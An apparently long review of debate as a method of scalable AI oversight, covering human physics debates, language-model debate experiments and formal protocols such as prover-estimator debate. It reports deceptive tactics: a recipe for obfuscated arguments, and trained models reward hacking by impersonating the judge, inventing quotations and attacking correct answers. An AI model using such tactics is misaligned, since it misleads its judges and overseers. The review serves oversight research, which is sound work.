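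|---|---|---|
| Uses 500 units | £200 | £150 |
| Uses 2,000 units | £500 | £600 |

The average bill is £325 if everyone chooses correctly and £350 if the regulator permits only tariff A. But a household that picks the wrong tariff pays an extra £50 or £100, so if a share *m* of each group chooses wrongly, the average bill with both tariffs is £325 + £75*m*. Offering both tariffs lowers the average bill only if *m* is less than one-third. Even above that share, permitting only tariff A adds £50 a year to the bill of each low-usage household that would have chosen correctly.

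In Oregon, more choice let some employees find plans that suited them better, but Abaluck and Gruber found that this did little to offset the bad plans that came with longer menus. Massachusetts lost very little variety, since almost every old plan survived in a similar form. The exchange later dropped one of its seven designs because few people wanted it. The case for variety is stronger for energy tariffs, because a website can work out a household's cheapest tariff from how much energy it uses, at least for people willing and able to use such a site.

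Some customers may leave the market when their preferred product disappears. Ericson and Starc cite a 2004 study by Amy Finkelstein, which found that the share of people with Medigap insurance fell when regulators introduced minimum standards for the policies. People who would have bought a cheaper policy with less coverage presumably went without one. A survey of the remaining policyholders would have missed these people and might have made the rule look successful.

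Debate designers could make the same mistake if they studied only the arguments that fit their format. An honest debater may have a correct answer that it cannot express in the permitted steps, just as a low-usage household may have no suitable tariff. To measure how often this happens, a designer would need to test the format on questions with known answers, including some whose answers are hard to express in it. The designer would also have to count the correct answers that lose because of the format, as well as the false answers it stops from winning.

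## Structured rules in debates between people

In 2019 and 2020, researchers at OpenAI tested debate formats on physics questions with known answers, using people in place of AI systems. Whenever a dishonest debater found a way to win, the researchers changed the rules and tried again. Few of the consumer studies tracked responses to successive rules in this way.

### Two experts and a lay judge

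The project began with the setting that Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe in *Writeup*. Two people who understood a physics problem argued about it in front of a judge who did not. One defended the right answer and had to be honest throughout. The other defended a worse answer by any means the rules allowed. Most of the questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little mathematics. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. (It stays the same.)

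The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90 percent of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. The debaters also had to understand why the answer was right. A question about slinkies, the toy springs, failed the second requirement. Videos showed what the slinky does, but nobody on the project could find a convincing explanation of why.

The first judges, recruited through the online marketplace Mechanical Turk, tended to rush. But debates still failed with very capable judges who spent about an hour on them and could question the debaters, so inattention was not the main problem. By the end of 2020, Barnes and Christiano accepted only judges who answered five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong.

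### Evasion and misleading implications

At first the debaters exchanged free-text statements of up to 350 characters. When the honest debater pointed to a flaw, the dishonest one could ignore the point, pretend not to understand it or ask something else, and judges lost track of which objections still stood. In one debate about melting ice, the honest debater asked whether uneven density would change the answer. The dishonest debater asked what "density varying" meant and added a new question.

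The team replaced free text with a structured format:

1. Each debater supports a position with two to four sub-claims, in no more than 250 characters altogether.
2. Each debater may object to any part of the other's argument.
3. A debater who receives an objection either concedes it or challenges it.
4. The next round deals with one challenged objection and nothing else.
5. When the debate reaches its maximum number of rounds, or no challenged objection remains, the judge decides the final round. Whoever wins that round wins the debate.

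Both debaters write at the same time, so neither can frame the debate by going first. The judge assumes that at least one debater never lies, so one proven lie can decide the debate. To make the test harder, the team let the dishonest debater choose which challenged objection to pursue.

A dishonest debater could no longer change the subject, but could still mislead the judge with true statements. In an invented argument about the ice cube, Alice, the dishonest debater, argues that the water level falls because ice shrinks when it melts and the air in the bubble escapes. Both statements are true, but they don't support her answer, because part of the cube was above the water, and the meltwater fills the space that the submerged part took up. If Bob, her honest opponent, may only attack individual sub-claims, he has nothing false to attack.

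To address this, Barnes and Christiano added a standing question to every round: given the answers in this round, which answer to the main question is better? Bob can direct the debate to that question and explain why Alice's true statements don't support her conclusion.

The structured format also made ambiguity harder to deal with. Debaters had very little room to define their terms, and the judge focused on one small piece of the argument at a time.

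### Cross-examination

Suppose Alice claims that there are five prime numbers between 0 and 10, when there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7). She supports this with two sub-claims, that three primes lie between 0 and 5 and that two lie between 5 and 10. She lists 2, 3 and 5 if Bob attacks the first, or 5 and 7 if he attacks the second. Each sub-claim is true if "between" includes the endpoints, so a judge who looks only at the disputed one may not notice that Alice has counted 5 twice.

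Barnes and colleagues use a very similar example to explain cross-examination. The protocol saves a copy of each debater when the debater makes a statement. The opponent can question that copy later, and the copy has no information about which part of the argument the opponent has since attacked. Here, Bob asks the copy of Alice which of the two ranges includes 5.

| The copy's answer | Bob's objection |
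|---|---|
| Only the lower range | The upper range contains one prime (7), not two |
| Only the upper range | The lower range contains two primes (2 and 3), not three |
| Both ranges | Adding the two figures counts 5 twice |

Alice's copy could try to avoid committing her to one meaning by picking a meaning at random. But the rules let Bob ask the same question around ten times and show the judge whichever answers he likes. If the copy tossed a coin each time to choose between two meanings, all ten answers would match only once in 512 attempts, so Bob would almost always have a contradiction to show the judge.

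The same trick appeared in real debates. One dishonest debater argued that when air escapes from a floating iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and "its displacement increases", so water spills over the side of the tub. The displacement of the remaining ice does increase, but the displacement of the ice and air together does not. Honest debaters tried to explain the switch between these two meanings to the judge, but did not reliably succeed.

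Barnes told Filan (2021) in a podcast interview that she had first considered making debaters list in advance every claim they might need. Nobody could write such a list, because an opponent might ask about anything. Questioning an earlier copy of a debater commits the debater in much the same way without the list.

People can't be copied, so the human debates could only approximate this rule. If an answer surprised the opponent, the debaters went back to the earlier round and replayed the debate from there, which depended on their good faith. The team also designed a version in which a teammate who had seen only the earlier rounds answered for the debater, but had not tested it when Barnes and colleagues wrote. The examples therefore give good reason to think that cross-examination deals with simple ambiguity, but they don't test the rule as intended for AI systems. Barnes and colleagues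 also worried that training under the rule might never settle down. A debater would have to be unpredictable to its opponent and consistent with its own earlier copies, even though all of them were the same model. They suspected that this game has no equilibrium, meaning no pair of strategies in which neither debater could do better by changing only its own.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) gives a formal version with independent copies that cannot communicate. One debater writes out a whole computation, the other points to a step it claims is wrong, and the judge checks only that step.

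### Payments and probabilities

If the protocol picks a debater at random to choose the next topic, a dishonest debater can return to the same question whenever she is picked. The debate may then never reach a claim simple enough for the judge. If she can force endless draws, the method is useless even if she never wins. Barnes and Christiano therefore deducted a small part of a debater's score for choosing the topic, and ended the debate if neither debater would accept the deduction.

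Suppose a debater loses 1 point for each round spent pursuing a line of attack and gains 10 for winning. If Bob knows where Alice's mistake is and needs four rounds to reach it, he loses 4 points and gains 10. If Bob's argument has no mistake, Alice can keep losing a point each round without finding anything to win with. Barnes explained to Filan that the debaters can tell which line of attack will succeed even when the judge can't, and that the deduction makes them act on what they know.

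Allowing debaters to state probabilities created an incentive to exaggerate. Suppose claims of a certain kind are true 98 percent of the time. Bob says 98 percent and Alice says 99.99 percent. If whoever gave the truth the higher probability wins, Alice wins 98 times out of 100 by overstating her certainty.

Barnes and Christiano replaced wins with a scoring rule that compares the logarithms of the probabilities the two debaters gave to the truth. With natural logarithms, Alice gains about 0.02 points on each of the 98 true claims, or about 2 in total. She loses about 5.3 points on each of the two false claims, where she gave the truth a probability of 0.01 percent and Bob gave it 2 percent. She ends up more than 8 points behind, so she would do better to report the probability she believes.

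Another rule dealt with claims that depend on each other. Alice's case might need both A and B to be true, when Bob knows that one of them is false but not which. If he gives each a 50 percent chance, he seems to accept a 25 percent chance that both are true. The rules let him rate B on the assumption that A is true, so he can give B a zero percent chance in that case. This lets him express his doubt correctly, although he still doesn't know which claim is false.

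### The obfuscated argument

Barnes ran into this difficulty in 2019 while playing both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. As the honest debater, she was confident that, without friction, the water had to go equally far from both, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. She then argued dishonestly that one pipe squirts farther, using Bernoulli's principle, which links faster flow to lower pressure. She was fairly sure this argument was wrong, but couldn't find the mistake.

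By December 2020, Barnes and Christiano had concluded that dishonest debaters could often produce such arguments on purpose. They illustrate the problem with a debate about whether RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes, has any prime factors smaller than itself. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) puts the public record for factoring numbers of this kind at 896 bits, so 2,048 bits remains far out of reach for ordinary computers.

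Bob answers yes. A standard test can show that a number is not prime without finding its factors, and he gives a proof that the test works. Alice answers no and offers two sub-claims, that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below some number X and that it has none above X. She picks X so that neither debater can tell which sub-claim is more likely to be false. Bob knows that at least one is false, but if he could always tell which, he could keep narrowing the range until he found a factor. Alice can reply that Bob's proof also contains an error that she can't find, so the judge hears the same complaint from both debaters.

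Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to fool a real judge. Bob could explain that finding a mistake in his proof should be much easier than factoring RSA-2048, so Alice's failure to find one is more telling than his. They worried more about arguments that look like honest ones, for which they give a recipe:

1. Start with the answer you have to defend.
2. Choose a related sub-claim that is probably true if your answer is right and about 50 percent likely if it is wrong.
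3. Make sure that it sounds like something an honest debater would say, and that it would help your case if it were true.
4. Argue that the sub-claim is true and that it implies your answer.
5. Defend both of those statements in the same way, and repeat.

Their example from formal logic shows why this works. Let F be a false claim and A a claim with an even chance of being true. Alice asserts A and that A implies F. Exactly one of these statements is false. If A is true, the second is false, because a true claim cannot imply a false one, and if A is false, the first is false. She then splits each statement in two with a new even-chance claim, which gives four statements, only one of them false. After ten rounds she has 1,024 statements, still with only one false. A judge who checks 50 of them at random has less than a 5 percent chance of finding it.

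A ban on long arguments would restrict honest debaters too. The honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano sketched for comparison already had around 30 steps when less than half complete. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99 percent sure about a single step. At 99 percent certainty per step, 30 independent steps would leave a 26 percent chance of at least one error.

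An honest expert may also recognize a bad argument for reasons that are hard to explain to a judge. For example, someone who has solved many mechanics problems may sense that arguments from energy usually work out more cleanly than arguments from forces. The judge cannot check that experience within the debate.

Another possible rule would make both debaters write out their whole argument beforehand and let each quote from the other's. According to a reply to this suggestion under Barnes and Christiano's post, it would work, but only for arguments short enough to write out in full. Researchers had hoped debate could settle questions whose full arguments are far too long for that. In theory, debate can settle problems in PSPACE, and cross-examination extends this to NEXP, a class believed to be larger, but both results assume debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano concluded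 that when debaters' computing power is limited, a judge can essentially trust only what the debaters have the resources to verify. Later protocols such as prover-estimator debate avoid obfuscated arguments only under certain assumptions about how stable an argument is.

Their evidence is qualitative and comes from a small group of researchers and contractors. They report that they could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, but they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. Barnes told Filan that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for the work, and that the team had not robustly shown that the strategy succeeds. To find tougher opponents, Barnes posted *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol* in August 2020, inviting outsiders who were good at argument and deception to try to beat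 trained honest debaters, with prizes as a possible next step. Rewarding people for defeating the rules is a better test of re-optimization than any in the consumer disclosure trials.

### Displacement or an older limit

The OpenAI record can be read as a case of displacement. The rules fixed how debaters stated claims, chose the next topic and expressed uncertainty, but left them free to choose their own sub-claims, and the remaining deception ended up there. Barnes and Christiano add that obfuscated arguments also occur in free-text debates, where they are less obviously useful because a dishonest debater can already be ambiguous, divert attention or misinterpret the opponent. An obfuscated argument takes more work than any of these, so a debater has more reason to build one once the easier tricks stop working. The payment rule may even help the dishonest debater, because an honest opponent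 who has to search for the flaw pays for every wrong guess.

On the other reading, the rules exposed a limit that had always been there. The original proof by Irving and colleagues assumed perfect debaters, and Barnes and Christiano say that Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that perfect play might require impossible amounts of computation. The new observation in 2020 was that people could often create such situations in ordinary language. Returning to free text would not remove these situations, and it would let dishonest debaters use their easier tricks again.

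The second reading better explains why obfuscated arguments exist, since format rules did not cause the debaters' inability to find the flaw. The first reading may still be right about how often dishonest debaters use them. Barnes and Christiano describe tricks and remedies but do not count wrong verdicts, which calculating a displacement share would require. Barnes believed that the rule changes had fixed ambiguity and the failure to focus on the right point. If she was right, judges would still make fewer mistakes overall unless obfuscated arguments fooled them as often as the old tricks had.

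The rules also did not address the judge's motives, which a deceptive debater could exploit too. Barnes told Filan that the team had assumed judges would follow their instructions. She gave the example of a student debating team that argued the judges ought to vote for it because its answer would make debating more fun, and so benefit students. *Optimal play in human-judged Debate usually won't answer your question* argues that this is a general problem with judges who care about the consequences of their verdicts. A debater might do better by promising such a judge a good outcome than by answering the question. Structured claims and cross-examination could make every statement about an iceberg precise without preventing this.

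## Quotation, turn and critique rules in debates between language models

Once language models could argue in ordinary prose, researchers could run thousands of debates without human debaters. The format rules they chose are simpler than cross-examination. Software checks quotations against a source text, and debaters have a word limit and a fixed number of turns. Each debater may also have a set role, such as proposing an answer or criticizing it.

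Most of the experiments use fixed models, which follow the rules in a prompt and learn nothing from winning or losing. These experiments have the same limitation as the laboratory tests of key-facts sheets, in which sellers could not respond to the sheets. Fewer experiments train the debaters, which lets them adapt to the rules. Very few of either kind change one format rule and keep everything else the same.

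### What a quotation check leaves open

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), two debaters read a science fiction story about 28,000 characters long and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge could not read the story. Each debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation. The software highlighted quotations so that the judge knew they were genuine. The judge decided when to end the debate, and their score fell slightly with each extra round.

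The highlighting guarantees only that the quoted words appear in the story. Suppose a story contains the sentences "Mara told the captain she had burned the map. She was lying." A debater trying to convince the judge that the map is gone can quote the first sentence and pass the check. In a debate, the opponent can then quote the second sentence, but a consultancy has no opponent to do so.

With people as debaters, judges were right 84 percent of the time in debates and 74 percent in consultancies. The debates used only 61 percent as much quoted text as the consultancies, so having more genuine quotations did not make up for letting one side choose them all. In 52 percent of the consultancies that misled the judge, the consultant did so by obscuring the relevant evidence. When GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, replaced the human debaters, debate did no better than consultancy. Michael and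 colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not yet have been good enough at arguing or deceiving.

A few months later, Khan, Hughes and colleagues got better results from AI debaters on the same kind of question in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Each debater drafted 16 versions of an argument, and a second model picked the most persuasive. Debates lasted three rounds, with at most 150 words per argument. The software marked a quotation as verified if it matched the story, ignoring punctuation and capitalization. A debater could therefore, in principle, have turned a question into a statement by changing its punctuation, and the quotation would still have been marked as verified.

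| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues also ran one of the few clean tests of a format rule, letting the same AI debaters use quotations only, arguments only, or both. The AI judge was least accurate with arguments alone, because a debater with the wrong answer could make things up. It was much more accurate with quotations alone than with both, so adding arguments to the quotations helped the dishonest debater more than the honest one. The researchers kept the arguments anyway because people find them more natural to read than quotations alone.

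Relying on quotation alone suits debates about stories, where all the evidence is in the text, but judges still make errors. Human judges chose the wrong answer in 12 percent of debates. The most common reason was that the debater with the right answer had picked poor quotations, which happened in 67 percent of these errors. In 26 percent of the errors, or about 3 percent of all debates, the right answer was hard to demonstrate with any quotation, though an error could have several causes. Such answers fit the debate format badly, much as a single energy tariff fits some households badly, and they are rarely counted.

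The quotation check also works only if the judge relies on it. Khan and colleagues told their AI judges to trust only verified quotations, but the judges sometimes accepted unverified ones.

### Critiques and rebuttals from fixed models

A quotation check is little help to a judge who already has all the evidence but cannot work out what follows from it. Zachary Kenton and others tested debate in such settings in 2024 and found little or no benefit. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that it sometimes helps, using 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. One instance of a strong model, the proposer, submitted an answer and defended it. Another instance, the critic, agreed or disagreed and gave reasons. A weaker model received the problem, the answer and the exchange, and judged whether the answer was correct.

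Elasky and colleagues used a fairer form of consultancy than the usual one. With no critic present, the proposer defended its own answer, so it never had to argue for something it thought was false. They scored the judges with macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct answers and how well it identifies wrong ones, so a judge that approves everything scores badly. They also read samples of the judges' correct verdicts to see how often the judges had checked the answer themselves.

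| Debater and judge | Task | Change in score from consultancy to debate, in points | Judge checked for itself in consultancy | Judge checked for itself in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
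| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones in the first three pairings, but had no real advantage in the last two. The judges in those last two pairings also checked less after seeing a critique, and tended to summarize it instead of testing it. The first gain depends partly on the wording of the judge's prompt, since it fell to 7.3 points with a simpler one.

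Both explanations fit the results, and five pairings are too few to distinguish between them. In a later post, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) added mathematics problems and stated the condition differently, saying that debate helps once the judge is above a certain level of capability. The earlier work had found that a judge's ability to solve the problems did not predict where debate would help. A designer would therefore do better to measure the critic and the judge on the intended task than to rely on either description.

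Elasky and colleagues also removed the rebuttals and kept only the opening statements. In the three pairings where debate helped, the judge's score did not measurably change and 94 to 99 percent of the verdicts stayed the same, so nearly all the benefit to the judge came from one independent critique.

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, found that rebuttals mattered more in another 2026 experiment. For each of 28 questions, it generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and, in the longest format, 20 rebuttals to each critique. This let it calculate what would happen if the proposer always submitted the best-rated of ten or twenty solutions. Selecting solutions this way imitates some of the pressure of training without changing the model.

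Without a critic, picking the solutions the judge rated highest made the proposer less accurate on programming problems. Adding a critique reversed this, and adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further. Rebuttals also helped on logic puzzles but hurt on formal mathematical proofs. To check whether the additional text alone explained the gains, Arcadia Alignment let the proposer think for as long as the critique and rebuttal would have taken. Debate still did better on programming and puzzles, but the extra thinking helped more on the proofs.

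A difference between the judges can reconcile the two results on rebuttals. Elasky and colleagues' successful judges could check an answer themselves, so they could use the first critique to find what to check. Arcadia Alignment's judge had to give its verdict in a single token, the smallest unit of text a model produces, so it had no room to reason. Such a judge has more to gain from seeing the debaters test each other's points.

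Weak judges do not always benefit from longer debates. When Khan and colleagues extended their debates to as many as six rounds, GPT-3.5-Turbo, the weakest judge, became significantly less accurate after the second round, while GPT-4-Turbo stayed about as accurate as before. The researchers also compared debaters aiming for 100, 200 and 300 words, and the AI judge favoured the longer arguments even when they were worse. Without a word limit, the researchers could not tell whether a change to the debaters had improved their arguments or only lengthened them.

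The choice of judge can matter as much as the format. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used one format throughout, with three turns per debater and up to 100 words per turn. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as mirror life. Judges picked an answer before and after reading the debate.

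| Judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84% | 91.33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma-3-4B were statistically significant. People who read a consultancy instead of a debate did not improve.

The study's title overstates how clear the difference is between people and AI judges. Carro and colleagues balanced the human group so that about half began with a false belief to correct, whereas most of the AI judges already knew most of the answers. When they instructed AI judges to hold true beliefs in half the cases and false ones in the other half, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from about 50 to 60 percent and GPT-4o from 54 to 61 percent, but Claude Sonnet 4 still did not improve. The format that helped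 people did not help some AI judges and misled others, so a format that works with human judges needs to be tested separately with an AI judge before the AI replaces them.

### Rewarding agreement instead of victory

A debater assigned a side has to keep defending it even after its opponent has convinced it. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead let two fixed models that disagreed about an answer adopt each other's answer after any exchange. The models looked for the crux, the premise or step on which they differed, and stopped when they agreed or after five turns.

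The test used 620 graduate-level and expert-level questions on which exactly one of the two models was right at the start. Weak judges chose correctly 62.1 percent of the time after the collaborative exchange and 49.2 percent after a debate in which neither side could concede. Judges who read separate advice from both models were right 57.0 percent of the time, so they did worse after the debate than when the models didn't interact.

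In this collaborative format, however, the judge has little to do. The models agreed in at least 96 percent of cases, and the judge accepted their joint answer in 605 of 607. If the judge had always sided with the more accurate model, it would have scored 64.6 percent, but it had no way to identify that model. For one pair of models, Jiang and colleagues found that collaboration beat debate by 6.3 points with the weakest judges but lost by about 3 points with stronger ones.

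The models sometimes agreed on the wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an "agreement trap". Jiang and colleagues assume that both models reason in good faith. This assumption matters more than the difference in scores, because the rule removes the opponent's reason to expose a flaw. Models rewarded in training for reaching an agreement that the judge accepts could learn to agree on whatever the judge finds easiest to believe. Jiang and colleagues did not train models under their rule, so nobody yet knows whether this would happen.

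### Debaters that learn the rules

Training rewards debaters for finding tactics that the rules don't prohibit. The first clear success in training debaters came from *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), which reported that judges became more accurate when debaters had trained against copies of themselves. Earlier training had produced no significant improvement. As in the experiments by Michael and Khan, the debaters argued about stories that the judge couldn't read.

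Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, moved to mathematics problems that the judge could see in full. RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, trains a model on the verdicts of an AI judge. Reward hacking means earning favorable verdicts by exploiting the judge's mistakes. The researchers trained a model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash family. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, was the judge and was not trained. The proposer's reward was the share of the judge's eight votes in its favor. The same model played the critic, which received the remaining share. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure accuracy.

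Without a critic, the proposer learned to insert comments in which it pretended to be the judge or an opponent. By 30 percent of the way through training, it did this in about 90 percent of its solutions. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and the proposer's reward kept rising as its accuracy fell.

With a critic, the proposer's accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without one, and then stayed close to that peak. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3 percent, so debate closed about 45 percent of the gap between training without a critic and training with the answers. The stability is more useful than the modestly higher peak, because a developer without an answer key cannot tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

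Kenton and colleagues also varied the number of turns, first with the standard judge and then with a weakened one that could not reason privately and had to reply in fewer than 50 words.

| Turns | Order | Standard judge | Weakened judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Proposer | Proposer learns to exploit the judge | Proposer exploits the judge very quickly |
| Two | Proposer, critic | Accuracy stays near its peak | Judge holds up better than with one turn |
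| Three | Proposer, critic, proposer | No advantage over two turns | Judge holds up best, and accuracy nearly matches that of the standard judge with two turns |

This comparison of two-turn and three-turn debates is the best available test of a turn rule with trained debaters, but adding the third turn also gives the last word to the proposer instead of the critic. A version in which both debaters submitted their final statements simultaneously would show how much of the benefit comes from the additional turn.

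An experiment by Wells and colleagues, which Kenton and colleagues compare with their own, suggests the last word may matter a good deal. The proposer's answers to mathematics problems became more accurate during training, but the critic learned to attack solutions in harsh, emotive language whether or not they contained an error, and the judge rejected a growing number of correct ones. In a version with four turns, the critic first called the solution correct, then condemned it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The experiment used one training run per format, on problems the starting model could mostly solve already.

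The two projects also differ in how reliable the judge was, and the evidence does not show why. Kenton and colleagues used harder problems and more capable models, and they limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge preferred longer ones. The limits prevented this, and all three gave similar results. The researchers give no detailed figures for the runs without a limit, so the size of the effect is unclear. They expect trained debaters to exploit the judge unless the rules restrain them.

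The critic then turned partly to tactics the limit did not cover. It complained about ambiguous wording in the problems, and at 150 words it used bold type and emphatic language. These tactics rarely won a majority of the votes with the standard judge, so the limit seems to have prevented more deception than it shifted into other forms. However, an honest critic may not be able to explain a subtle error in 150 words.

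The weakened judge was much easier to fool. In two-turn debates, the critic often invented quotations from the proposer's solution or falsely said that the proposer had misread the question. Software like that in the story experiments could catch the invented quotations by searching the solution for the quoted words, but Kenton and colleagues did not try this. When the proposer had a turn to reply, it used capital letters and accusations, but the judge paid more attention to the mathematics than in two-turn debates.

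The role assigned in the prompt did not determine how the critic behaved after training. One prompt told the critic to act as an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions, while another told it to present the strongest case against the proposer. Training rewarded both critics only for votes against the proposer, and both ended up attacking and nitpicking in the same way. Elasky and colleagues' critic was free to agree but was not trained on such a reward, so its relative honesty is weak evidence about how a trained critic would behave.

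Rewarding a critic for honesty is difficult. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers to reward a critic, and it learned to recognize right and wrong solutions quite well. When they rewarded it for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge either was too inconsistent to learn from or changed its verdict too rarely.

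Debate rules backed by a mathematical guarantee can also fail in training. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained agents to play prover-estimator games, for which theory predicts that ideal players would be honest. The agents instead settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed nothing useful. Guan and Hou conclude that training may never reach honest play.

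Kenton and colleagues also tested a rule that required the proposer to write its solution in numbered steps, each with a character limit, so that the judge could check one small piece at a time. The proposer's accuracy peaked lower than with free-form solutions and then fell faster. The researchers think that meeting the format took capacity away from the mathematics, but they did not study the solutions closely enough to confirm it. Because the test had no critic, it also does not show how numbered steps would work in a debate, where an opponent could tell the judge which step to check.

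## Rules on how a claim may be broken into sub-claims

A debater can obey a character limit on each step of an argument and still choose steps that hide a mistake. Theorists have designed three debate protocols to address this and proved what honest and dishonest debaters can achieve under each. The proofs apply only to certain kinds of argument, so the protocols are useful only if those kinds are common. In each protocol, Alice defends an answer and Bob challenges it.

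### Writing out the whole argument

In doubly-efficient debate, the earliest of the three, Alice must write out her whole argument in steps that a person could check, and the judge checks only the step Bob disputes. This avoids obfuscated arguments. An honest debater needs little more computing power than it takes to solve the problem, and can win even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

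*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* gives the example of a research review on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice's instructions are to leave out studies with clear flaws. When she excludes a study, she states how likely a person is to agree that it is flawed, say 75 percent. If Bob objects, the judge asks a number of people only whether that study is flawed, and Alice wins if the share who agree with her is close enough to 75 percent.

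The number of human answers needed grows with the square of K, which measures how far the final result can shift when those answers shift slightly. It does not depend on the length of the review. Even with K = 1, the constants in the published protocol imply about 20 million answers. Theorists often choose constants that make a proof easy, so a practical version might need far fewer. If people always gave the same answer to the same question, one answer would be enough.

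Because the judge can only estimate what people think, Alice can give slightly wrong figures without losing the debate. In the model by Holland and colleagues, this tolerance lets her pass on unrelated information, and the total amount can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. They suggest that Bob also compare her figures over several rounds, which would reveal a consistent bias in one direction.

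The protocol covers only problems whose full solution a person could check, given enough time, but an AI system may reach answers through computations that nobody could write out in checkable steps. A programmer's version of the protocol would require Alice to document how and why every piece of her code works. In the prime-counting debate, by contrast, Alice expands only the part of her argument that Bob disputes, which saves a great deal of work but allows obfuscated arguments.

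### Prover-estimator debate

Prover-estimator debate keeps this saving and gives Bob an easier job. He does not have to find the false sub-claim, only to say how likely each one is to be true. The current version of *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* sets out these steps, slightly simplified here:

1. Alice answers the question. Bob states how likely each answer is to be right, and Alice earns a small reward in proportion to the probability he gives hers.
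2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into sub-claims.
3. Bob states how likely each combination of true and false sub-claims is.
4. The judge works out what Bob's new figures imply for the current claim. Alice gains if his earlier figure was off in the direction she named, and loses if it was off in the other. Bob's score is the reverse of hers.
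5. Alice chooses a sub-claim to pursue, and the debaters return to step 2.
6. At the last level, a person judges the remaining claim, and the judge scores Bob's probability against that answer.

Suppose a claim is true if at least two of its three sub-claims are true, and in fact all three are. Bob dishonestly gives the claim a 40 percent chance of being true. If he then admits that the sub-claims are true, his probabilities are inconsistent and Alice gains. To stay consistent, he must give a 60 percent chance to outcomes in which at least two sub-claims are false. The least conspicuous way to do this is to spread the doubt evenly, which gives each sub-claim a 40 percent chance of being false.

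Alice knows the sub-claims are true, so she picks one and continues. Bob's error has shrunk from 60 to 40 percentage points, but the stakes rise by the same factor of 1.5 at the next level, so he gains nothing by delaying his exposure by a person.

If the claim instead depends on 100 sub-claims all being true, Bob can defend his 40 percent figure by giving each sub-claim a 0.6 percent chance of being false. Each of those figures is almost right, so Alice has no large error to point to.

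The stability condition rules out arguments of this kind. It requires that if Bob's probability for each sub-claim is off by at most ε, his probability for the conclusion is off by at most ρ × ε. The smallest ρ that meets this condition is 1.5 for the argument with three sub-claims and 100 for the one with a hundred. The designer fixes ρ in advance, and the stakes grow by that factor at each level.

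If Alice can answer every sub-claim correctly and her splits stay within ρ, she can secure an expected reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) whatever Bob does, where d is the number of levels. With three levels, that is 1/256 of the stake in the final round when ρ = 4. When ρ = 100, it is one hundred-millionth, which is far too little to train on.

A dishonest Alice can still produce an obfuscated argument, with one false sub-claim hidden among ten. Bob gives each a 10 percent chance of being false, and Alice can't predict where he is wrong because she doesn't know which one is false either. More generally, whatever strategy Alice uses, Bob has a reply that limits her average reward to about 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions she answers correctly. If she lies on a fifth of the questions, she loses about a fifth of the reward. This holds even when her splits are unstable, since the stability condition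 protects an honest Alice.

The guarantee against dishonesty holds only on average over many questions, and Bob's reply depends on Alice's strategy. The proof constructs that reply using a procedure that consults the correct answers, so a developer could not run it and would have to hope that training produces something similar. In the proof, the size of Bob's computation grows with q × 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims in a split. That factor is about 1,500 for three sub-claims and more than 10 billion for ten.

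Bob must also know roughly what Alice knows. In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's forum post *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Irving says that a stronger Alice could make arguments that Bob has no defence against.

### A limit on how sensitive an argument may be

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Jiawei Li, Zhiyang Xun, Lijie Chen and Jonah Brown-Cohen, October 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of arguments. The debaters first agree on a rule for combining sub-claims, for example that a claim is true if most of its sub-claims are true.

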